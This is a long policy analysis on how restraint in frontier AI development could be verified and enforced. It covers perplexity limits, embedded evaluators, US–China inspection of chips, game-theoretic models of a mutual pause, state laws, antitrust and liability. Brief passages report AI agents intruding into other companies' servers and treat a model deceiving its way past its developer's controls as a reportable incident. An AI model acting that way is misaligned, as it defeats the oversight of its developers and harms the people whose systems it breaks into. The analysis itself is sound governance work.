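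Measuring perplexity has an advantage over counting computing power because perplexity would reflect better methods, at least when they improved pretraining. METR found that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from a faster increase in computing power for training, so a limit on computing power could miss gains from such methods.

But perplexity does not reflect what happens after pretraining, as Pachocki admits. Models that reason at length before answering are far more capable, yet their perplexity is no lower. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. A perplexity limit set in 2023 could have allowed nearly all of the progress between them. Pachocki also concedes that the score does not correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Near the lowest possible score, a tiny drop could mean a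 large gain in ability.

Comparing developers is harder still. Each tests its models on different text, and OpenAI's published figures come from tests on its own private computer code. Developers also cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total score of 200 nats (about 289 bits). If one divides the passage into 250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.8. If the other divides it into 200, its log-perplexity is 1.0, and it looks much worse. Dividing the total by the passage's length in bytes would give both models about 0.29 bits per byte.

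Microsoft has shown that comparison is possible when a rival co-operates. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called this a special case, because Microsoft had access to the text and splits it into tokens the same way OpenAI does. Anthropic had not published comparable figures by the time Mowshowitz wrote. He thinks securities law may have prevented this until 14 December, the end of a quiet period after Anthropic's share sale.

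Companies normally want a good score, but a developer close to a perplexity limit would want a bad one. It could get one by testing an earlier version of the model or choosing a kind of text the model had hardly trained on. Someone independent would have to run the test on the actual model, so perplexity would give embedded evaluators something to measure but would not replace them. No limit has been set yet, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki proposed neither a first limit nor a date.

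### What verification costs

The risk developers raise most often is that their secrets will leak. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, restricting what they can take off site and making them wait before joining a competitor. The risk is harder to manage when evaluators are checking a developer's pace, because the facts that explain its speed are the ones its rivals would most like to know. Evaluators could reduce the risk by publishing only an answer, such as whether a run had started, and keeping the evidence private, but the public would then depend even more on their honesty.

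Evaluators are under some pressure to be less honest. They have little to report without access, so a developer can punish an honest evaluator by withdrawing it. An evaluator may also be tempted to sell itself to a developer. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Developers could reduce these pressures by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the evaluators.

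False assurance may be the worst of the drawbacks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and that what they don't have time to read is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". How far a clean report should reassure anyone depends on how many breaches the evaluators would have caught, which the company's press release probably wouldn't reveal. If an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer is cheating, a clean report from evaluators who catch half of all cheats should lower that to 18 per cent. If the evaluators catch only one cheat in ten, it should fall only to 28 per cent.

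### Can restraint begin before anyone can check it?

Restraint has already happened without outside verification. The biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 had no inspectors, and OpenAI's training pause in September 2026 ended before its embedded evaluators had signed their contracts. OpenAI says the pause had a "real competitive cost", NDTV Profit reports.

Unverified restraint is most likely to last where cheating gains little or soon becomes obvious. If a developer would gain only 1 from a secret breach and lose 40 if discovered, a chance of discovery above one in forty is enough to deter it, and ordinary leaks might provide that. Developers could reasonably start now by promising to keep their test agents off the open internet, hold back a dangerous release or take a short pause. An agreement among close rivals to slow their training for a year would be less likely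 to last without verification, because each would have a lot to gain by cheating and would know that the others did too.

Waiting for perfect checks would also waste time. METR's team started at Anthropic 33 days after Amodei's pledge, and OpenAI took 65 days to sign agreements that gave less than Altman had promised. Developers could hold back a little during such negotiations and agree to more restraint as evaluators gain access. Anthropic is well placed to try this, since METR's team already works there. It could ask the team to publish the date its delayed pretraining run begins and whether any similar run took place earlier.

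## Could the United States and China adopt and check the same restraint?

Embedded evaluators could tell OpenAI whether Anthropic is really slowing down, but they cannot tell either company what DeepSeek or Alibaba is doing. If the American companies slowed down together, they and their government would still worry that a Chinese developer might overtake them.

### Why American restraint depends on China

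American officials treat the country's lead in AI as a defence. In November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). How long those developers could stop without losing their lead depends on its size. That is hard to measure because tests of released models don't cover the ones that developers keep for themselves.

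*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes a six-month lead, based on the range of four to eight months suggested by forecasters at the AI Futures Project. That range is the forecasters' judgement, and Gan presents his numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of what either country can do.

If the leading country stops, the follower may need more than six months to close a six-month lead. In Gan's model, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader (diffusion). Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks, and the follower must increasingly rely on its own research. Let *u* be the follower's speed from diffusion divided by its speed from its own research when the leader stops. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, catching up takes (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u* times the original lead.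 When *u* is close to 0, this multiple is close to 1, so a six-month lead lasts about six months. When *u* is 3.9, diffusion supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's progress at the time the leader stops, the multiple is 2, and the same lead lasts a year.

Gan did not measure China's dependence on American progress. He worked it out from the lead and catch-up time he had assumed. If China does depend on American progress this heavily, American companies could stop for several months and stay ahead, and Anthropic's six-week delay would hardly matter.

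A long slowdown is riskier. In Gan's earlier model of three companies, the best common rule left 0.06 per cent of computing power for capability research. When he adds a foreign rival that keeps racing, the rival overtakes companies following that rule after about 14 months. To stay ahead, they would need to use at least 0.85 per cent. The best share he finds is 2.5 per cent, which leaves a 57 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 80 per cent if everyone races. More than half of the remaining danger comes from the rival.

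Chinese open-weight models also limit what American restraint can achieve. If an American developer withholds a model, its customers may be able to download a Chinese one instead. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Open release does help restraint in one way, because foreign governments can test a published model instead of guessing how far China has got.

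### What the two governments have said and agreed

When President Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he spoke in general terms about restraint, saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that people always control it, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chinese developers have mostly not joined American developers in their commitments, from safety frameworks to the White House Accord. But a Chinese company would struggle to defy its government, so official promises probably matter more there than corporate ones.

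The two governments announced formal talks on AI in September, when Xi visited Washington. On 25 September the White House introduced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese State Council confirmed both the next day, but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

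On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the talks to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither aim would limit the models either country trains.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described something closer to a norm of restraint. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second phrase is much narrower. Stealing files from a foreign ministry may involve a military decision, but few officers would call it a major military action, so a rule limited to major actions would not cover most hacking.

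The two countries kept competing throughout. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese customers' remote use of advanced chips, and Beijing objected. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called on all nations to agree that humans must keep control. Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and Burnham hopes its members will sign a "Manchester Compact" that November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how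 developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

In a letter supporting Burnham, the UK AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had spoken to Burnham two days before the announcement, shared the prime minister's statement online. He called human oversight and adaptable safety standards essential and said he looked forward to working with governments, according to *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026) from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 (Phoenix). Hassabis has supported a principle, but he has not promised that Google will do anything in particular, because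 the Compact has no agreed text yet.

Burnham's guardrails would have developers be open and accept outside checks, but not slow down. That should make the Compact easier for Washington and Beijing to sign, though it might also mean the Compact changes little. Trump may still refuse, since Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) says he claimed in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. It adds that the American counterpart of Britain's institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

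### How could inspectors check a limit on training?

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a treaty that forbids any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train. Chips are physical objects that only a few factories make, so inspectors can count them.

Each government would begin by declaring its large data centres and the number of AI chips in each. It would also move chips from smaller sites into declared ones, so that inspectors had fewer places to visit. This would be easier because most of the world's AI computing power is already in relatively few large data centres.

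Inspectors would then compare the declarations with records of chips made and sold. New chips would be easier to trace, since each could go straight from the factory to a declared site. Older chips are harder, especially smuggled ones, which leave few records. The count would have to be very accurate, because if records showed that a country had received a million chips and it declared 970,000, the missing 30,000 could be enough to train a frontier model.

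Visits would show whether the declared chips were there. To find undeclared sites, governments could study satellite images and look for buildings that use unusual amounts of electricity. Military data centres would be the hardest to check, because a government might refuse to admit inspectors either to hide a training run or to protect ordinary secrets, and outsiders could not tell which.

Inspectors would also have to check claims about what the chips were doing. Under Barnett's plan, companies could keep running existing models for customers, so monitoring equipment would need to distinguish that work from training, ideally without exposing anyone's code or data. If governments did not trust the equipment, they could let inspectors see everything the chips ran. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and invite their rivals to confirm that the chips had no power. This would be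 convincing, but it would also stop the chips' useful work.

Manufacturers could build some of the checks into the chips. For example, a chip might have to prove its location securely before it would work, which would make smuggling far less useful. Barnett says monitoring methods need to advance beyond prototypes. They would also have to withstand attack by a government that had the chips and could take them apart.

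Better algorithms would steadily weaken the limit. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 3,300 in a year at the lower rate, and about 170 at the higher rate, few enough to hide in an ordinary office building. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research on better algorithms. To enforce such restrictions, they might track leading researchers and interview them regularly, which would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

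Barnett wants governments to steer small buyers towards renting chips remotely instead of owning them, because rented chips stay in large data centres where inspectors can find them. But America's November rules make renting harder for Chinese customers. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was building its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If he is right, counting China's chips would be easier now than after its own factories can make advanced ones in large numbers.

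### The nuclear comparison

The United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites under the START treaties, although neither trusted the other. Mauricio Baker studied that history in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) and concluded that, with enough preparation, inspectors checking large-scale AI training would face problems no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. Governments would first need secure ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and a partial inspection system set up early enough that they could extend it quickly once they had the political will. Gan draws two lessons from Baker's work: it is important to detect cheating quickly and to update the rules as technology changes.

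A 1989 American assessment of START, which Gan also cites, separated three tasks: gathering information, judging whether a violation mattered strategically, and responding in time. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on the second task. Each side had thousands of missiles, so hiding a few mattered little, but a single hidden training run could matter a great deal because the country that ran it could copy the resulting model as often as it liked.

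Inspection can also reveal too much. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a state's security. An inspector who sees enough of a data centre to recognise a training run may also learn how to copy it. Without any inspection, the two countries would rely on trust, as members of the Biological Weapons Convention did while the Soviet Union cheated.

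### Why a pause becomes harder to police

Gan examines how long two rivals could keep up a mutual pause. During the pause, both stop making AI more capable but continue safety research, and inspectors look for secret work. His main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances undetected gets 3.2, while one that keeps pausing as its rival advances gets 0.6.

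If inspectors catch a cheating country in time, its rival starts racing again and the cheating country's payoff is only 1.0. If the probability of this is *p*, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*p*. This falls to 2.5, the payoff from pausing, when *p* is about 32 per cent, so that chance of being caught in time is enough to deter a breach.

But inspectors have to find the breach before the follower catches up with the paused leader, which takes 12 months if the follower starts cheating at once. To have a 32 per cent chance of finding it in that time, they need to be good enough to detect a continuing breach after 31 months on average. In the example, inspection this good reduces the value of pausing by 0.86 for each country, to 1.64, which is still more than the 1.0 from racing.

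Inspection gets harder as the pause goes on because both countries keep adding computing power, which Gan assumes doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore runs faster and catches up more quickly, so inspectors have less time and must do more expensive work.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring | Payoff from pausing, after that cost |
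|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefit of the pause, and both countries would rather race, even though neither has cheated and the gap between their models has not changed.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring himself, so the date is only an illustration. It is also very sensitive to the model's assumptions. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. If both countries promised to do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors checked that they did, this would extend the agreement to month 25.5.

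The more evenly matched two countries are, the less time they have to respond. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and under Gan's main assumption about the cost of monitoring, an agreement between them could never begin. This gives Washington an argument for keeping China short of chips even if Washington wants a pause, though the chip controls are one of the things Beijing most resents.

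Some of the model's assumptions favour the agreement. In the model, cheating is a bad bet at the minimum level of monitoring, even though a country that cheats still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Few defence ministers would be satisfied with that. Another assumption makes the agreement look more fragile than it may be. Gan treats being behind during the pause as a serious loss in itself, but in his scenario a leader whose rival cheats from the first day still reaches the final level of capability first.

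Growing computing power shortens the time the agreement can last, so an obvious remedy is to limit new chips as well as training. Gan assumes this growth will happen, but he finds that the agreement ends eight months earlier if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, so slower growth should make it last longer. Barnett's plan to track every new chip would provide much of the system needed for such a limit.

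### Could one country promise restraint by itself?

If the two countries cannot agree on inspections, one might still try to reassure the other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a promise that the United States would never use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. This is a different kind of restraint from a training pause. Patell and Guest worry that a rival that expected to become unable to defend itself against the United States might attack before that happened.

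Such a promise is hard to believe because the temptation to break it would grow as AI became more powerful. Suppose the United States would lose 20 points in trade and reputation by breaking it and gain only 15. Rivals could then trust the promise. If powerful AI raised the gain to 100, they could not, and because they would foresee this, they would have reason to doubt the promise from the start. Intentions can also change, through an election or because great power changes the people who hold it.

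A government can make its promises in public so that breaking them would hurt it more. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. They also consider measures that would make the promise difficult or impossible to break, but some of these depend on technology that does not exist yet. They conclude that the United States would struggle to make its promise credible if everyone were certain that it was about to gain overwhelming power alone. Doing so would be easier if rivals doubted that AI could give any country such power, or that the United States would abuse it. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack.

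Pausing training avoids part of this problem because it concerns what a country is doing now rather than what it would do with powers it does not yet have. But a country can end a pause in a day, and a pause does little to reassure rivals unless they would find out if it ended.

Restraint by companies may not reassure a foreign government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. An official in Beijing who thinks this way could see a pause at Anthropic as a US government tactic, and would have no reason to copy it.

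### What delay could make impossible

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI while they are still deciding whether to use it. He sorts the obstacles by how easily they could be reversed. Governments can change their minds about inspections, and companies can lose political influence. It would be difficult to gather up chips after they had spread to many small owners, or to stop people from training one model across many small sites once they knew how. Better algorithms and the creation of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse.

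The last of these matters most because a model that needs tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to watch every small cluster that could run it. Deleting the model would not remove this need, because developers routinely make many copies during training and no known method can prove to a rival that every copy is gone. A treaty would therefore be worth much more if it took effect a month before such a model finished training than if it took effect a month after.

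Barnett's institute has long argued for halting the development of more powerful AI, and his paper reflects that view. He admits that nobody knows where the points of no return lie and treats this uncertainty as a reason to act early, but it would have been an equally good reason five years ago. His recommendations still hold up fairly well because they demand little compared with a halt. He wants governments to track chips, fund research on monitoring, learn what developers can do, and start exchanging information with China. All of these steps would also help a government that wanted only a modest slowdown.

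Together, Barnett's and Gan's arguments leave a fairly short period in which to begin a pause. It may be impossible to check if it begins too late, but if it begins too early, policing it may become too expensive before the most dangerous models are within reach.

### Why a ban on autonomous hacking would be harder to check

A state could break a ban on autonomous hacking without a large data centre, by running a legally trained model or a downloaded open-weight one on a handful of chips in an office. An inspector who had accounted for all but eight of a country's million chips could rule out a frontier training run but not a hacking agent.

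To prove a breach, investigators would instead have to start from the attacks and establish who sent the intruder, that it was an AI agent, and that no person had approved its steps. Late in November an attack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. According to the Associated Press, Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, but the authorities had not yet identified them. The lack of human approval would be even harder to prove, because a victim's records show the commands that reached its computers, and a command looks the same whether or not somebody approved it.

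Investigators would have to overcome all of these difficulties to prove a breach, so each one lowers their chance of success. Suppose they had a 50 per cent chance of identifying the sender, then a 60 per cent chance of showing that an agent did the work, and then a 10 per cent chance of showing that nobody had approved it. They would prove only 3 per cent of breaches.

Outsiders have done better when a developer helped them. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own models, and Anthropic discovered the 2025 Chinese-linked operation because the attackers were using Claude. A state that ran its own copy of a model would leave no records of that use with anyone else.

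An accused state could clear itself only by showing how its officers approved the operation, which would reveal the target, the tools and perhaps the officers' names. No intelligence agency would willingly give a rival that information. The agreement that Bessent described after Shenzhen has the same weakness, because neither country can see whether a human was involved in the other's military decisions.

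Csernatoni and Pawlak's less ambitious rule, which protects targets such as hospitals, would be easier to check if it also covered human hackers. Investigators would still have to identify the attacker, but not whether it had used human hackers or AI agents. The new incident channel could help with accidents. If a military AI agent strayed into a hospital's network, the state that sent it could warn the other side before anyone retaliated, though it would have to admit the agent was its own.

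### Which states would have to join?

The number of states that adopt a limit on training matters little. If a third of the world's states adopted one but neither the United States nor China did, it would reach Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold but change almost nothing. The two leading powers could first agree between themselves, and Barnett suggests that each could then bring in its allies. He warns that this will become harder if AI development spreads to more countries, or if more countries stop siding with either power.

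The next most important members would be the places that supply the chip industry, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and any country where a developer might build a large data centre to escape the limit. The G20, where Burnham wants to agree his Compact, includes the United States, China, South Korea and Japan, and the European Union represents the Netherlands there. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is not in the G20, and Beijing would object if Taiwan signed a treaty as a state.

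Britain can adopt restraint first without giving up much, because it has few frontier developers to hold back. For the same reason, its example is unlikely to persuade the American or Chinese government, each of which is waiting for the other to act. Britain's best source of influence may be Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company. The United States and China could avoid having to go first by signing a treaty that binds neither until both have ratified it, provided they agree on inspections beforehand.

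A ban on autonomous hacking would need many more members, because any state with competent hackers and a few chips could break it. Russia, Iran and North Korea would matter as much as most of the G20. But each state that kept the ban would do some good by itself, so the norm could spread gradually, as the landmine ban did, even if the United States and China did not adopt it together.

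## What would keep a norm of restraint in place?

A norm of restraint should last longer if developers are penalised for abandoning it. Governments, courts, competitors, customers and a developer's own staff can all do this. They can also penalise a developer for holding back, and some of them did so in 2026.

### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, made safety frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for developers' staff, explains that the law covers any company that has begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If the company also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must publish a framework and follow it. The state can fine it up to $1 million each time it violates its framework. The embarrassment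 would probably hurt more than the fine, since Anthropic took in about $1 million every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

The company still writes the framework, so it can avoid fines by promising less. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* points out that Anthropic wrote a separate document to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. Fines for broken promises give every company a reason to leave its more ambitious promises out of the binding document.

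Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or catastrophe. If an agent broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, the incident would count, at most, as a model using deception to get past its developer's controls.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reports and requires more detailed frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 adds a compulsory outside audit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026, says legislators removed the audit requirement from both the California and New York bills before they became law. CSIS found that the strictest state bills had failed, while those close to what companies already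 did had passed. Such laws are better at stopping companies from abandoning their existing restraint than at making them adopt more.

The European Union's rules reach further, because they start at 10²⁵ training operations, whatever the company's revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused, and must show in some other way that it meets the law. Signatories must generally bring in outside evaluators for a new frontier model, and must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The top fine is 3 per cent of turnover, which for Anthropic would be close to $1 billion at its sales rate in early 2026. But a company can put off some of these duties by keeping a model out of Europe.

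None of these laws limits how fast a developer may advance, and neither does the White House Accord. The Accord sets no penalties, but the government has begun to press its signatories. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

### The five principles and the bills in Congress

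In his November essay, Amodei outlined a federal law that would limit speed as well. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles:

1. Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they began training it and when they began using it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. A government body, or a tester that the government had approved, would test and audit models. Officials could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
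3. Developers would admit embedded evaluators.
4. After training a much more capable model, a developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. The regulator could extend the wait.
5. Officials could stop the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities.

The waiting period would be considerably longer than the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. If a new frontier model arrived every seven weeks, a 60-day wait would keep each one out of capability research until 11 days after its successor appeared, so researchers would always be working with a model at least one generation old. AI could contribute to at most about six successive rounds of improvement a year, or four with a 90-day wait.

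However, the rule would not limit the size of each improvement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who objects that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". A developer might also split one large advance into several smaller ones, each too small to trigger the wait.

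Another critic, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, likes much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for what it proposes. He says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had supported was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophe was imminent. To test Anthropic's commitment, Bullock proposes writing the law Amodei describes and asking the company to endorse it publicly.

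Members of Congress have written three bills along these lines. The best known is the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a bipartisan draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June. That draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Trahan's revised bill, which she outlined on 19 November, leaves stronger state laws alone and treats recursive self-improvement as a separate catastrophic risk. It would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but would not create binding federal safety standards. As of early December, it had not become law, and Obernolte, a Republican, had not formally joined the new version.

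The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to Amodei's fourth and fifth principles. It would let officials limit how quickly a developer's models improve, and it has a Republican sponsor. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and about 11 more frontier models would appear in that time at the autumn's rate. The third bill, the MONITOR Act, would require a licence before each release.

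President Trump would probably veto a strong bill, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. At least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives would therefore have to vote to override. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks a bill could probably get the 60 votes it usually needs to pass the Senate. He suggests starting with measures that already have support in both parties, such as making developers protect model weights from Chinese theft.

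California could move sooner. In November a state report proposed licensing auditors, setting minimum safety standards, letting officials limit the use of AI to design AI, and shortening the incident-reporting deadline to 48 hours. It also suggested that the state might choose each developer's auditor. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

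The report's most forceful proposal is to let officials order an emergency shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that an order would take effect at once, and the developer could then challenge it in court. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. Shutting down every Claude model would have cost Anthropic about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so developers would take the threat seriously. But an order could come too late if copies of the model were already running on computers the developer did not control.

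These proposals bind nobody until California's legislature acts. Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom vetoed a bill with a similar "kill switch" in 2024. In June, CSIS judged that the idea had lost support, but the summer's intrusions evidently revived it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to work with the legislature on the report. They consider the states the best hope for fast action.

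### Agreements between competitors

Developers could also promise one another to slow down and agree on a penalty for cheating. American antitrust law is an obstacle because it forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Courts usually condemn such agreements without asking whether the motive was good. In 1978, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition made buildings unsafe, and the Supreme Court rejected that defense. A judge might likewise reject the argument that developing AI more slowly makes it safer.

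A company can face a fine of $100 million or more for an agreement that violates antitrust law, its executives can go to prison, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. These penalties would fall on the developers that kept their word, and they could do little to one that cheated, since courts do not enforce illegal contracts.

Antitrust law allows restraint to spread by example, since a developer may pause alone and a rival may decide to copy it. Competitors may also agree on many kinds of safety standard, such as keeping test agents off the open internet, because those affect how they test their products more than how much they sell. Agreeing on how fast to develop AI is legally riskier, and a conditional commitment comes close to such an agreement. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a coupon publisher, of using a public call with investors to invite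 its only rival to raise prices. A chief executive who announces "we will pause if they do" is similarly offering terms to a rival.

The government could give the permission Amodei wants most quickly through a Justice Department letter saying that it did not intend to sue, but customers could still sue. A law exempting the talks from antitrust law would protect developers better. Congress has already allowed something similar for national defence. Under the Defense Production Act, companies that make a voluntary agreement gain a defence against antitrust claims.

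*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Even if the developers are sincere, there are good reasons to be wary. A joint slowdown would save each company billions of dollars on training while customers waited longer for better models. Executives who met to discuss training dates could easily go on to discuss prices or pay. They might also set safety standards that a newcomer could not afford to meet. A law that made every developer wait 60 days would need no exemption, because it would not involve an agreement among developers.

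The main argument for an exemption is that such a law may take too long. It would be reasonable to allow agreements only on training dates and waiting periods, with officials present, a public record and an expiry date after about a year. The exemption would not itself punish cheating, but it would let developers sign an enforceable contract. Each developer could, for example, deposit several billion dollars and lose the money if evaluators found that it had broken the agreement.

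### Customers, insurers, lenders and courts

Customers punished OpenAI in early 2026 for accepting the Pentagon's terms, but the company kept the contract. Customers are less likely to punish a developer for going too fast, since they benefit from better models and cannot see most of the risk.

Insurers can charge careless companies more, as the nuclear utilities' joint insurer does. If an insurer expects a careless developer to cause $10 billion of damage once in 100 years and a careful one to do so once in 500, it should charge the careless developer about $80 million more a year, which is less than Anthropic earned in a day in early 2026. Saving that amount might pay for better monitoring but would hardly persuade anyone to delay a profitable model. Insurers also respond only to losses that someone can claim for, and an unreleased model that speeds up research harms nobody who could file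 a claim.

Lenders and landlords could make safety a condition of their loans and leases. Anthropic's equipment lease mostly discourages restraint, because the rent is due even during a pause. A lender could instead let a borrower delay payments during a safety pause, but would presumably charge for that option.

Government purchasing also worked against restraint in 2026, when the Defense Department excluded Anthropic for keeping its two limits on military use. A government that wanted more caution could use its purchasing to encourage it, for example by buying only from developers that give independent evaluators access. However, military officials are unlikely to favour suppliers who might refuse their requests.

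Civil liability is more promising for harms with an identifiable victim. In mid-November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* links to news of another suit, which asks a court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing AI, a pause that no legislature has approved.

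Norms can influence negligence claims. A victim must usually show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and courts consider what others in the industry do. If every other developer kept its test agents off the open internet, the one that didn't would look careless. But companies cannot avoid liability just by agreeing to take few precautions. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tugs carried them.

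Amodei thinks developers should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obey every AI law. The SAFE AI Act would go further and make them liable for unintended actions by their models against outsiders. Neither rule would be enough for the worst dangers, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and a catastrophe could leave no one able to sue.

### Staff who would refuse

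Finnemore and Sikkink observed that professions turn norms into habit by training their members. A doctor who breaks medical ethics can also lose her licence, but AI researchers don't need a licence to work. If a researcher breaks a norm of restraint, colleagues can still think less of them or refuse to work with them. Researchers who object to what their employer is doing can resign, which deprives the company of their skills and may hurt its reputation with potential recruits.

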